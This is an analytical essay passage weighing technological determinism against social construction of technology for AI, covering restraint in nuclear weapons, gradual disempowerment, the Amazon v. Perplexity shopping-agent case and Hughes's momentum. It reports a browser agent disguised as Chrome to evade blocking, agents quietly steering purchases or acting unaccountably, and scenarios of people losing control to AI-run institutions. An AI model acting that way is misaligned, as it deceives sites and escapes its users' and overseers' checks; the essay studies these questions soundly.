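Such cases are good evidence that a particular inventor rarely matters, but weaker evidence that a particular society doesn't. Bell and Gray lived in the same country and applied to the same patent office, and Hall and Héroult had learned much the same chemistry. A proper test needs societies that had no contact with each other, so Barnett and colleagues turn to the Aztecs. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilisation that had developed apart from his own for over ten thousand years, yet had irrigation, cities on a grid, currency, tax officials and professional soldiers. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and add that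 octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved very similar eyes.

People have held back some technologies, which Barnett and colleagues explain by arguing that restraint is easy when a substitute is available. Americans could stop building nuclear power stations because they had coal and gas. Barnett and colleagues say restraint failed with nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. They expect attempts to prevent a technology to fail whenever it offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage.

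In their view, AI that replaces workers offers such an advantage because, unlike AI that only assists them, it can work without a person present. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. The same reasoning applies to almost every job, so a country that refused to automate would fall far behind the others.

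That may well be true of a country that refuses alone. But inevitability follows only if rivals also never manage to refuse together, and the essay supports this premise mainly with a list of past failures.

### Drago's reply

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* answers the essay section by section. The title refers to the theologian John Calvin, who taught that God chooses whom to save before they are born. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI that works for individual users, so both sides of this dispute have a commercial interest in it.

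Drago begins with the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the inventions that separate civilisations share. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but had no carts, even though the Maya built raised roads, one of them over sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no animals suited to pulling carts. Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs.

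If he is right, societies do not always use the most efficient method they know. But the example barely weakens Dafoe's version of the argument, because the Aztecs could manage without carts while none of their neighbours had any. Carts came to Mexico with the Spanish conquest, much as steamships came to Japan. Drago's remarks on evolution are a stronger objection to both versions. Spiders have eight eyes and people have two, and both have survived. Competition removes designs that lose, but it may leave several that win, and we need evidence to tell whether it has done so with AI.

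Determinists sometimes set aside cases like the wheel because, they say, premodern societies were not really technological. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, argues in *No True Scotland* that nobody has found a defensible way to separate technological societies from others. If we define a civilisation as a society with certain technologies, it is no discovery that all civilisations have them. The essay's comparison of Aztecs and Spaniards runs some risk of this circularity, since it dwells on stone monuments and bureaucracies, which are how people usually recognise a civilisation.

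Drago's best example is renewable energy. For a long time it could not compete with coal and oil on price. Governments subsidised it and investors funded it because they wanted an alternative, and solar panels became cheaper as manufacturers produced more of them. Barnett and colleagues treat the existence of a substitute as a given, but in this case people set out to make one. Drago hopes that developers can do the same with AI that assists workers, and he expects a large market for it among people who want to keep their jobs.

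This is a strong point, but the method is slow. It took decades of public support, and the world still burns a lot of coal. Dafoe considers such efforts important but doubts that they are often practical. Someone has to find two feasible paths at a moment when a push would make a difference, and then predict where each leads. Inventors could have designed the seat belt before the car, but choices are rarely that clear. Drago's case also rests partly on the state of AI in 2025, when assistive tools were more useful than clumsy agents. That lead has shrunk now that agents can finish tasks that take a person about a week.

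Drago finds it suspicious that Mechanize recruits engineers to bring about something supposedly inevitable. This is not quite fair, because Barnett and colleagues openly say that people can hasten full automation, and that they want to. But if people can hasten it, they can presumably also slow it down, and a thirty-year delay would last most of a working life. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technodeterminist, objects to Mechanize on similar grounds. Its author thinks Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia left it slowly and peacefully, while India's independence came with millions of refugees and hundreds of thousands of deaths.

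Drago's most serious charge is that no evidence could disprove the essay's claim. If people develop a technology early, the claim's defenders can say that it gave no decisive advantage, and they can say the same of anything people never develop. A fair test would specify in advance how large an advantage the technology offers and how long a refusal must last to count as evidence against the claim. Barnett and colleagues specify neither, so they could dismiss any refusal as a delay.

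### The record of restraint

Barnett and colleagues chose nuclear weapons as the true test of whether people can control technology, and the result is mixed. SIPRI (2026), a research institute that tracks armaments, counts nine nuclear-armed states with an estimated total of 12,187 warheads. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put about 9,745 of these in military stockpiles, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. DW reported that New START, the last treaty limiting the number of nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

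Although nobody has got rid of the bomb, most of the countries that considered building one don't have it. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and says that they abandoned the majority. If states always pursued a weapon that has no substitute, far more than nine should have nuclear weapons eighty years after the first test.

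A defender of the essay could answer that many of these states did have a substitute, because the United States had promised to protect them. South Korea, for instance, gave up its programme in the 1970s under American pressure and kept American protection. That is a good answer, but it weakens the essay's argument considerably, because if an alliance can replace a bomb, then whether a technology has a substitute depends partly on diplomacy.

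Barnett and colleagues themselves discuss human cloning as an exception. They say that it would take many decades to bring a competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. This is reasonable, since a clone of a genius would have to grow up before providing any advantage. Their explanation also fits Dafoe's theory, but it means that cloning does not yet provide much evidence for either side.

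Encryption supports their argument better. By their account, the United States classified strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s and promoted a chip with a back door for the government, but the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread across the internet. One country was trying to stop something that anyone could copy for free. A nuclear bomb, by contrast, needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which few states can make and which inspectors can look for. AI resembles nuclear weapons in that training the best models takes scarce chips and large data centres, but once a developer publishes a finished model, people can copy it as easily as encryption software.

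Some of the essay's older examples are weaker. It says that Catholic monarchies censored the printing press and failed to curtail Protestantism, but Spain, which censored heavily, stayed Catholic.

Maas's list on the other side is much longer, with about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, though Maas says many still need a lot more work. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, with 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it.

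Those who refused some of these technologies may have given up little. A bomb of that size would have had few uses, and a nuclear-powered aircraft was probably not worth the money. Maas accepts that the motives for restraint are often hard to establish, but he warns against assuming that technologies nobody built could never have worked. He also suspects that people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop far better than those that were planned but never built.

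Even so, he is cautious about AI. States and companies found it easier to drop a technology that took a long time to develop and earned nothing in the meantime, or one that a single institution controlled. AI makes money at every stage of development, and rival companies in several countries are working on it. To control it, governments will have to restrain many developers at once.

### Ten developers

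An example with invented numbers shows why it is so hard for every developer to hold back. Suppose ten developers know how to build a dangerous kind of agent, and each independently holds back with probability 0.9. The probability that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so there is a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead, even though nine of the ten hold back on average. With twenty developers, the chance that all of them hold back falls to 12%.

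Better intentions make it more likely that all ten hold back, but for a 90% chance, each would need to hold back with a probability of about 0.99.

Suppose instead that one body decides for all ten, and that it is no wiser than they were, so it also chooses restraint with probability 0.9. The chance that all ten hold back then rises from 0.35 to 0.9. However, the agreement has to include nearly everyone. If one developer stays outside and decides alone, the chance drops to 0.81, and if three do, it drops to 0.66.

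A mistake by the common body also becomes a mistake by all ten developers. The chance that all ten would go ahead was one in ten billion when they chose separately, and it is one in ten under the common body. This increase matters a great deal if the harm grows with the number of dangerous agents, but hardly at all if one can do as much harm as ten.

The body also has to keep choosing restraint. If it votes once a year, with the same 0.9 probability of choosing restraint each time, the ban has a 35% chance of lasting ten years. Barnett and colleagues could fairly take this as support for their view that restraint only delays the outcome. But the delay would probably be much longer than under separate decisions. If ten developers each decided again every year, restraint would have only a 4% chance of lasting even three years.

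In reality the developers would watch each other. A company that would rather wait may go ahead because it expects a rival to, in which case 0.9 is too optimistic. An agreement can remove that motive if each company can check that the others are complying. Coordination would then both align the ten decisions and make each developer more willing to hold back.

### When institutions no longer need people

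Barnett and colleagues think full automation would be good, bringing great wealth and cures for many diseases. But Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within twenty years, and a two in three chance within a hundred. According to Drago, Mechanize expects government support, investments and charity to make up for lost wages, and points out that rich countries already redistribute income on a huge scale. Whether those countries would continue to do so under full automation depends on why they do it now.

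*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without them. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. If it treats them badly enough, they may strike, emigrate or mutiny, so even a dictator has some reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. No society has ever been able to do without people, so they easily overlook how much they benefit from being needed.

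As AI takes over more of the work, people lose the influence they had through their work. A company replaces its staff because its competitors have replaced theirs. The former staff have less money, so they matter less as customers, and a government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies has more reason to listen to those companies than to the unemployed. Losses in one area add to losses in another, since rich companies can influence politics and the media, and weak governments find it harder to regulate rich companies. Kulveit and colleagues fear that at some point people could no longer reverse the process.

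People could lose control "even if every AI does exactly what it's told", as Wiblin says when introducing an interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper. The accounting firms that would all rather have clerks face the same problem on a smaller scale. Chin and colleagues describe the loss of control as a build-up of many small delegations, each often rational for whoever makes it. They add that nobody is in charge of humanity as a whole, and that it has no control loop that anyone designed.

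*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares such a future to states that live on oil revenue and do not depend on their citizens' labour. The comparison is useful, but the paper wrongly says that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens. Saudis cannot vote their rulers out, however, which suggests that people whom the state does not need may keep an income and still have little say in how they are governed. Norway also earns a lot from oil but is a stable democracy, probably because it already was one when it found the oil.

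Much depends on how complete the automation is, because people could keep considerable leverage if they remained necessary for even a few essential jobs, as air traffic controllers do today. The scenario also requires people to let the process continue while they can still stop it. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for taking uninterrupted technical progress for granted.

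But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, coordination becomes harder the longer people wait. Only governments can enforce an agreement among ten developers, and citizens have less power to demand one once their government no longer depends on them. Drago wants developers to build assistive AI while ordinary people still have money to spend on it, and *Position* recommends that governments introduce its tax while they still have a reason to care.

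## The social construction of technology

Dafoe grants that the designers of early bicycles could have settled on another shape. The social construction of technology, a rival school, explains a machine's form by the social groups involved. Its best-known case study is how those designers settled on the bicycle's familiar shape.

*The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) borrows its approach from the sociology of science. Some sociologists had argued that scholars should look for the same kinds of causes behind true beliefs, such as the belief in X-rays, and false ones, such as the belief in N-rays, which a French physicist thought he had discovered in 1903. Under the same principle, a historian of technology cannot explain the modern bicycle's success by saying that it worked better, because people first had to agree on what a bicycle was supposed to do. The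 historian has to explain how they came to agree.

### The high-wheeled bicycle

In the 1870s and 1880s the usual bicycle was the Ordinary, or penny-farthing, whose rider sat almost directly above a huge front wheel. The pedals turned this wheel directly, so one turn moved the rider forward by the wheel's circumference, about 4.5 metres for a 56-inch wheel and 3.2 metres for a 40-inch one. At sixty turns a minute, the large wheel went 16 kilometres an hour and the small one 11.5. A man who wanted to go faster without pedalling faster needed a bigger wheel, but he then sat higher and had further to fall.

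People disagreed about whether that was a defect. Most riders were "young men of means and nerve" who cycled for sport and wanted speed. Women and older men saw the Ordinary as a machine that threw its rider over the handlebars when it hit a stone. Pinch and Bijker call people who share an understanding of what a technology is, and of what problem it solves, a *relevant social group*. Its members need not own the technology. The bicycle also had a meaning for "anti-cyclists", who threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels.

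A group may need to be divided if its members see the machine differently, so the study treats women cyclists separately. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way of getting to church. By 1890 manufacturers were exhibiting many low bicycles adapted for women.

The central claim is that such differences shaped the design of the machines. Makers who saw the Ordinary as a fast machine built even larger front wheels, while those who saw it as dangerous made the wheel smaller and moved the saddle back. The second approach led to Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879, which had a chain to the back wheel. A chain lets a small wheel turn several times for each turn of the pedals, so riders no longer needed a high wheel to go fast. Pinch and Bijker use the term *interpretive flexibility* for cases where different groups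 understand a new technology differently and would also design it differently.

### How the argument ended

*Closure* is the point at which people accept one version of a technology and stop arguing about its form. The low "safety" bicycle took nineteen years to reach closure. By 1898, a customer could ask for one and expect a diamond-shaped frame, a rear chain and air-filled tyres without specifying them.

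John Dunlop and his supporters offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration, which was bad on low bicycles. Racing cyclists rode high ones and did not think they had a vibration problem. Engineers expected the tyres to slip on muddy roads, and the public thought they looked like sausages. When an air-tyred bicycle first appeared at a race track, the spectators laughed until it beat every rival. Soon all serious racers used air tyres. They still did not think vibration was a problem, but they had accepted the tyre as a solution to a different one, how to go as fast as possible.

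People can also end an argument without solving the problem, as long as the groups that matter believe it is solved. The makers of the Facile, a fairly tall bicycle, advertised its "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were dangerous.

The tyre example supports this school less well than it first appears to. Cyclists chose racing as the test, but the result depended on how rubber and air behave on a track. They also switched because anyone who kept the old tyres lost, which is a reason Dafoe would recognise. Pinch and Bijker reply that nothing made racing the right test. Few families choose a car by its performance in Formula One, and speed may not be what matters most in a bicycle either.

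A later episode supports their point better. In 1933 Francis Faure broke the record for distance cycled in an hour on a recumbent, a bicycle whose rider lies back. The next year the sport's governing body banned recumbents from competition, and racers have used upright bicycles ever since. The faster design lost because one organisation had authority over all the races, whereas ten competing AI developers have no such common body.

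### What people take an AI agent to be

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to book its staff's business trips. The laboratory that developed the agent sees a product, and probably a step towards more capable ones. The employer sees cheaper bookings. The office assistant who used to make the bookings may see a rival, or the end of the dullest part of the job. The airline sees a website visitor that never looks at the hotel offers. A regulator wants to know who pays if the agent books the wrong week, and a safety researcher worries about software that has a credit card and goals nobody can fully check.

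These people would also build different agents. The employer would like one that rarely asks for approval, while the safety researcher would have it stop before every payment. The airline wants it to announce that it is an agent. The regulator wants a record of each step, which the assistant might welcome if it showed who made a mistake. None of these arguments is over. "Workers" are also no more a single group than "cyclists" were, because many programmers are glad to hand work to an agent while others in the same office fear for their jobs.

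AI developers compete on benchmarks much as cyclists competed on race tracks. One such benchmark is METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an agent can complete, often at 50% reliability. A travel department could hardly use an agent that got half of its bookings wrong, however long it could work alone. But if task length becomes the accepted measure of a good agent, the argument over what makes an agent good may end, as it did for the tyre. People might then stop asking when an agent should work without supervision and consider only how long it can.

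### Amazon v. Perplexity

The groups have had to state their views in court in one dispute, over whether a website must admit a person's shopping agent. Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon for the user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next.

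Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it would not allow this. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that, by Amazon's account, the two companies had agreed to a pause on such shopping in 2024, and Perplexity later broke the agreement by disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. The argument was largely about the "user-agent string", a line of text that a browser normally sends to websites to identify the software. A string that revealed the agent would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity chose not to use one.

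When Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, the two companies understood the same software very differently. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports Amazon's complaints that it had to filter out visits by AI before charging its advertisers, and that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery for the customer. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Both could be right, since Perplexity can attract shoppers by sparing them the advertisements that Amazon is paid to show.

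The law they argued over, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, dates from 1984, and Congress aimed it at hackers. It punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, so the case depended on who was entering Amazon's computers. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at the checkout. Amazon pointed out that Perplexity had described the Assistant as behaving "like an efficient human shopper", and argued that Perplexity was responsible because its servers directed the Assistant. Each side's description was awkward for its own business. Perplexity promotes Comet as having an agent that shops for people, but told the court that the agent was "mere computer software". Amazon, which had launched its own agents that year, stressed how much Perplexity's agent did by itself.

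A district judge found the case a close call but sided with Amazon, issuing an order against Perplexity that Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) dates to 9 March 2026. An appeals court suspended the order within about a week and set it aside on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote that Perplexity's Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The user enters Amazon's computers with the tool's help, and Perplexity's own machines never contact Amazon's. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers accomplices to a crime.

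Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless" (quoted in Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon lost again on 10 September. The lawsuit continues in the lower court.

The judges decided only that this anti-hacking law probably does not bar this agent, so for now websites do not have to admit shopping agents. Smith noted that Amazon can still set terms of service for its users, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways or on other facts. He expected the legal understanding of agents to change as they become more sophisticated.

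Pinch and Bijker would predict much of this. Two companies described one piece of software in incompatible ways, and a design feature, the label, depended on whose description prevailed. Trade associations for airlines, retailers and news publishers filed briefs, as did civil-liberties groups. The judges based their ruling on an interested group's description of how the Assistant works, taken from the brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others, because they found it the clearest.

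But the case also fits Dafoe's view fairly well. Both companies sell agents, and they fought over whose agents may shop where. Even if Amazon won everything it asked for, people would still shop by agent, perhaps Amazon's. The groups may be settling the details of a technology that competition would have brought anyway, as cyclists settled the shape of the bicycle frame. How much control that leaves people depends on how much the details matter. Here they matter a good deal, because they affect whether the agent works for the shopper or the retailer.

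### Is AI a normal technology?

In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar outlook to AI as a whole. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they reject the idea that it determines its own future. They do not mean that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

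Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on the gap between inventing something and using it. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned whole buildings around many small motors and reorganised the work. Each step takes time and gives managers, unions and lawmakers a chance to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more of people's work to consist of directing and checking AI.

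They have since made the claim more clearly conditional. In a joint article in November 2025 with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, they agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it came soon. Models have improved quickly since then, but the essay is mainly about how fast organisations change, so this does not by itself refute it. A more serious difficulty is that agents may be able to do much of the work of redesigning a firm, which would speed up the slow step that gave people time to intervene. Some delay would remain, because a firm would still need customers, permits and its board's agreement.

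Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, go further and deny that large models are agents. They compare them to writing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A language model condenses a vast amount of text, much as a price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants. People mistake the model for a character because they have always used characters, from Hercules to Peter Rabbit, to think about complicated things.

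This was a reasonable description of a chatbot in March 2025, but it has held up poorly as a claim about what the technology can become. Farrell and colleagues held that making models larger would not turn them into agents, and that systems able to act on a changing world and revise their picture of it were very far from human abilities. An agent that works for days, tests its own changes and tries another route when they fail does a fair amount of that. Even if the model merely condenses text and the harness around it makes the agent, as one can still argue, the difference will matter little to a website owner who finds the agent on their site.

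The comparison with markets is more useful, though it isn't very reassuring. Nobody thinks a market has a mind, yet Farrell and colleagues describe how markets ignored carbon emissions, and how central banks watched a few key statistics while trouble built up in housing before the crash of 2008. A technology can therefore escape control without being an agent. Farrell and colleagues add that people inside and outside the institutions worked for a long time to establish libel law, peer review and deposit insurance, which tempered earlier technologies of this kind.

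### Resistance, and the belief that it is useless

Forecasts of gradual disempowerment tend to leave out people's efforts to change course. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. Nobody in them strikes, riots or elects a different government. Jedlička thinks this treats people as passive observers of their own decline.

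He gives examples of people who resisted new technology. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to poison the data that models learn from. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, unlike many of those displaced by earlier machines, and may find it easier to organise. It may not matter whether AI caused a particular round of layoffs, because people act on what they believe caused it.

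Conflict over a technology does not always give people control of it, however. The British government sent troops against the Luddites, and the mills kept their machines. In 2023, after a long strike, Hollywood's writers won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI. They had leverage because they had a union and the studios still needed scripts, but Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of leverage. As Jedlička acknowledges, Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt, which they expect states to suppress with AI-enhanced security forces. His criticism shows that a smooth decline is less likely than the scenarios suggest, but not that people would win the fight, and he says that a failed uprising could strengthen those in power. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenario for years before anything interrupted it.

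His other argument is that forecasts can affect what they predict. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, for example, they withdraw their money and it fails. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development, whether or not the AI ever arrives. An alarming forecast may lead to a ban that prevents what it predicted. People who think that agents are inevitable, however, have little reason to campaign for a ban, which makes agents more likely.

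In the example of the ten developers, if such a belief lowers each one's probability of holding back from 0.9 to 0.7, the chance that all ten do so falls from 35% to about 3%. The forecast then looks correct, though the belief did much to bring about the outcome. So when Barnett and colleagues say that the future of AI is already written, their essay also slightly influences what happens. The bank example has limits, though. A belief can ruin a bank because banks depend on confidence, but no amount of confidence will make a badly designed model work.

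### Winner's objections

In 1993 Langdon Winner criticised this whole way of studying technology in a reply called *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. The title refers to the scholars' promise to open the "black box" of technology, meaning the finished device whose workings and history nobody questions any more. Winner complained mainly that they explained how a device came to prevail but said little about how it then affected people's sense of themselves, communities or the distribution of power. He also objected that they stayed neutral about whether the result was good or bad, much as sociologists of science stay neutral about whether a theory is true.

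Winner also asked about the people whom nobody consults. A scholar who looks for groups that took part in an argument will find those who could make themselves heard. Winner noted that some decisions "never land on the agenda at all". In the Amazon case, the airlines had lawyers, but the staff of small shops that depend on people browsing did not file a brief. The court had no occasion to ask whether people should be buying things this way. Winner traced such omissions to deeper structures, such as class and the economic system, which limit what any of the groups can propose.

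Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, defends the constructivists. He says their neutrality is only a method, so a historian who refuses to explain a machine's success by its efficiency can still think the machine harmful. He denies that the approach treats all groups as equal, and says closure usually does not come from democratic agreement. He also rejects Winner's wish for a moral standpoint from which to judge technologies. In his view, weak groups usually know what they want and need resources more than advice from philosophers.

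Aibar's most hopeful claim is that closure is never final, because people can always reopen the argument over a technology if they put in enough work. That condition makes the claim hard to refute. If a town tries to get rid of cars and fails, Aibar can say that it did not work hard enough, just as Ellul can say of any surviving custom that technique has not reached it yet. The claim becomes informative only when somebody says how much work is needed, and whether it increases as a technology spreads.

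Other sympathetic scholars conceded more to Winner. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, found that research on the method had neglected structure, and borrowed concepts from organisational sociology and political economy to correct this. Bijker had already tried to address the problem in 1995 with the "technological frame", which *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'* presents as an answer to such critics. A frame consists roughly of the goals, theories, tests and habits that members of a group share, and it limits which designs they can take seriously. For example, an engineer who has spent ten years improving scores on a benchmark will probably think a disappointing agent needs a better score.

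The frame helps explain limits within a group but is less useful for explaining power between groups, which was Winner's main concern. He seems to have the stronger argument about consequences, and Aibar partly agrees, conceding that his colleagues cared too little about politics. Still, Pinch and Bijker did look beyond the race track. They included women, who could hardly ride the machine at the time, and the low bicycle is harder to explain without them. Winner's objection is therefore a reason to look harder for missing groups and to keep studying the machine after people have accepted it, but it does not show that the groups had no influence.

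### When the artefact makes choices

The social construction of technology explains machines by what people think of them. This method could have trouble with agentic AI, which, unlike a bicycle, can choose what to do. Brey (2005) distinguishes several ways to understand the agency of artefacts. Realists think an artefact can have agency in its own right, while constructivists trace it to how people interpret the artefact and behave towards it. Actor-network theory, which the sociologist Bruno Latour helped to found, does not divide the world into social and technical parts, and describes people and things in the same terms.

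The appeals court came close to the constructivist position, at least for the purposes of one statute. It treated the customer as the one shopping, even though the Assistant does the comparing and clicking. That view will hold up as long as the agent does roughly what the customer asked. If the agent buys forty kettles instead of one, people can settle by argument whether the customer, Perplexity or the laboratory that trained the model should pay, but somebody has to examine the agent to find out why it ordered forty.

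Unexpected behaviour by AI agents is less new than it sounds, because artefacts have always done things that no group wanted. The Ordinary, a high-wheeled bicycle, threw riders over the handlebars whatever they thought of it, and Pinch and Bijker treated this as a problem to which people responded. Their method can treat an agent's unexpected choice the same way, as long as people notice what the machine does and argue about it.

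That condition is harder to meet with agents than with bicycles. A rider who falls off a bicycle knows it at once, but a customer whose agent always passes over the cheaper shop may never find out. An agent can also shape how people interpret the technology, for example when they ask it which agent to buy or let it draft their complaint to the regulator. Pinch and Bijker studied advertisements as attempts by manufacturers to influence what a bicycle meant to people. An agent's advice could play the same role, though the manufacturer might not know what advice the agent was giving.

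A constructivist can answer that people still train the agents, buy them and decide when to trust them, so there are still groups to study. That is true today, but the method depends on evidence of what people wanted, such as letters, patents and disputes in magazines. If a shopper's agent and a seller's agent agree on a kettle overnight, the shopper may not be able to tell a historian why they chose that one.

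## Technological momentum

Pinch and Bijker's history of the bicycle ends soon after people had agreed on its shape. Thomas Hughes was more interested in the years that follow, when factories, laws and careers have grown up around a technology and somebody wants to change it. Colleagues writing in the Society for the History of Technology's *Thomas P. Hughes* credit him with much of their field's vocabulary. He edited a book of constructivist essays with Pinch and Bijker in 1987, but he thought their account worked best for young technologies and that determinists had the better argument once a technology was large and mature. He made this case in an essay for that book and again in "Technological Momentum", in Merritt Roe Smith's collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994).

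### Systems and the people who build them

Hughes studied systems rather than single machines. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), he counts turbines and high-voltage lines as parts of an electrical system, along with power company management, university engineering departments, investment banks, regulators and public opinion.

*System builders* are the people who make such parts fit together. In *American Genesis*, his history of American invention, Hughes describes how they connected machines to mines, factories and banks, and set up large bureaucracies to manage the resulting systems. The inventor Elmer Sperry often had to create a company as well as a device, because few established manufacturers would abandon a product in which they had already invested money and skill.

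As systems grow unevenly, some parts fall behind and hold back the rest. Hughes called such a part a *reverse salient*, a military term for a stretch of front line that has failed to advance. Sperry's gyrocompass was a response to one. The magnetic compass had been disturbed first by the change from wooden to iron hulls and later by electric motors. Guns could also shoot further, so a small error in the ship's heading led to a wider miss. Navies in an arms race were willing to pay for a remedy, and by the eve of the First World War Sperry and others had built a compass that relied on the earth's rotation instead. Ellul also thought that technical changes create problems which call for more technique, but Hughes can say who noticed this problem and who paid to solve it.

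Another of his terms, *load factor*, is the average output of a system divided by its maximum output. A power station that can deliver 10 megawatts but averages 3 has a load factor of 30%. The owner has to pay for the whole station either way, so electricity gets cheaper if customers use it at different hours. Streetcars ran all day and lamps burned in the evening, so power companies had a reason to serve both and to expand. Data centres probably create a similar incentive. People ask chatbots questions mostly during waking hours, but agents can work through the night, so owners of expensive chips have a reason to promote agents.

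### Electricity in London and Chicago

Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single, cheap electricity supply from a few large stations under the system builder Samuel Insull. Greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and 49 types of supply system, with ten frequencies and 24 distribution voltages. Hughes remarks that a Londoner's toaster, office lights, street lamps and reading lamp might all use different kinds of electricity.

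He traced the cause to a series of laws that Parliament passed from 1882 onwards, which kept electricity supply within local government boundaries. The British cherished their parishes and counties, but these could not regulate or buy a power company that spread across several of them. The engineers' professional body complained of "arbitrary boundaries, mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin". He found no technical cause. British physics was excellent, the universities taught electrical engineering about as well as those in Germany and the United States, and engineers had designed the small stations with care.

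This is a problem for Ellul's view, since the engineers knew which system was more efficient and lost the argument for decades. As a result, Londoners had expensive power and used little of it. The choice also became hard to undo. Parliament did not set up a national grid until 1926, after the wartime pressure that Dafoe describes, and hundreds of local suppliers survived until the state took them over in 1948. London's arrangement had gained momentum, which came more from law and local pride than from big machines.

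### How a system gains momentum, and loses it

Hughes used "momentum" to mean that a large system tends to keep going in the same direction. He did not think such a system ever became autonomous. Its mass consists partly of equipment and partly of people whose jobs, training or investments depend on it. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) quotes a passage from his book *Networks of Power* in which the system includes companies, government agencies, professional societies and schools that "shape and are shaped by the technical core of the system".

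Hughes introduced the idea of technological momentum in 1969 with a case in which skilled people mattered as much as equipment. The German company BASF had built huge plants that made ammonia by combining hydrogen and nitrogen at high pressure, first for fertiliser and then, during the First World War, also for explosives. After the war it still had the plants, and engineers with rare experience of high-pressure chemistry. They looked for other uses for hydrogen and found a way to make methanol, then developed a process for making petrol from coal. This petrol cost far more than ordinary petrol, especially once the Depression had pushed down the price of oil. By then BASF was part of the chemical giant IG Farben, which had spent so much on the process that it turned to the state for help. In December 1933 Hitler's government guaranteed a price for the petrol.

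Nobody at the ammonia works in 1913 had planned this. But the firm could have written off its investment, and it needed a government that wanted domestically produced fuel for its own reasons. Momentum explains why the engineers had something to offer the Nazis, but it explains much less of why the Nazis accepted.

In the 1994 essay, Hughes argued that a system with great momentum can still change direction if people put pressure on many of its parts at once. His example was the American car industry after 1973. An oil embargo made petrol expensive, so drivers bought small imported cars, and Detroit lost sales. Environmentalists persuaded voters and politicians to support limits on pollution and fuel use, and engineers then found ways to meet them. Probably none of these pressures would have been enough alone.

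The philosopher Andrew Feenberg is gloomier about the same industry. In the essay *Momentum*, he describes American carmakers as so committed to big vehicles that they were heading for disaster, to Toyota's benefit. The two accounts are largely compatible. The pressure of the 1970s did change the system, but American carmakers returned to big vehicles when petrol became cheap again.

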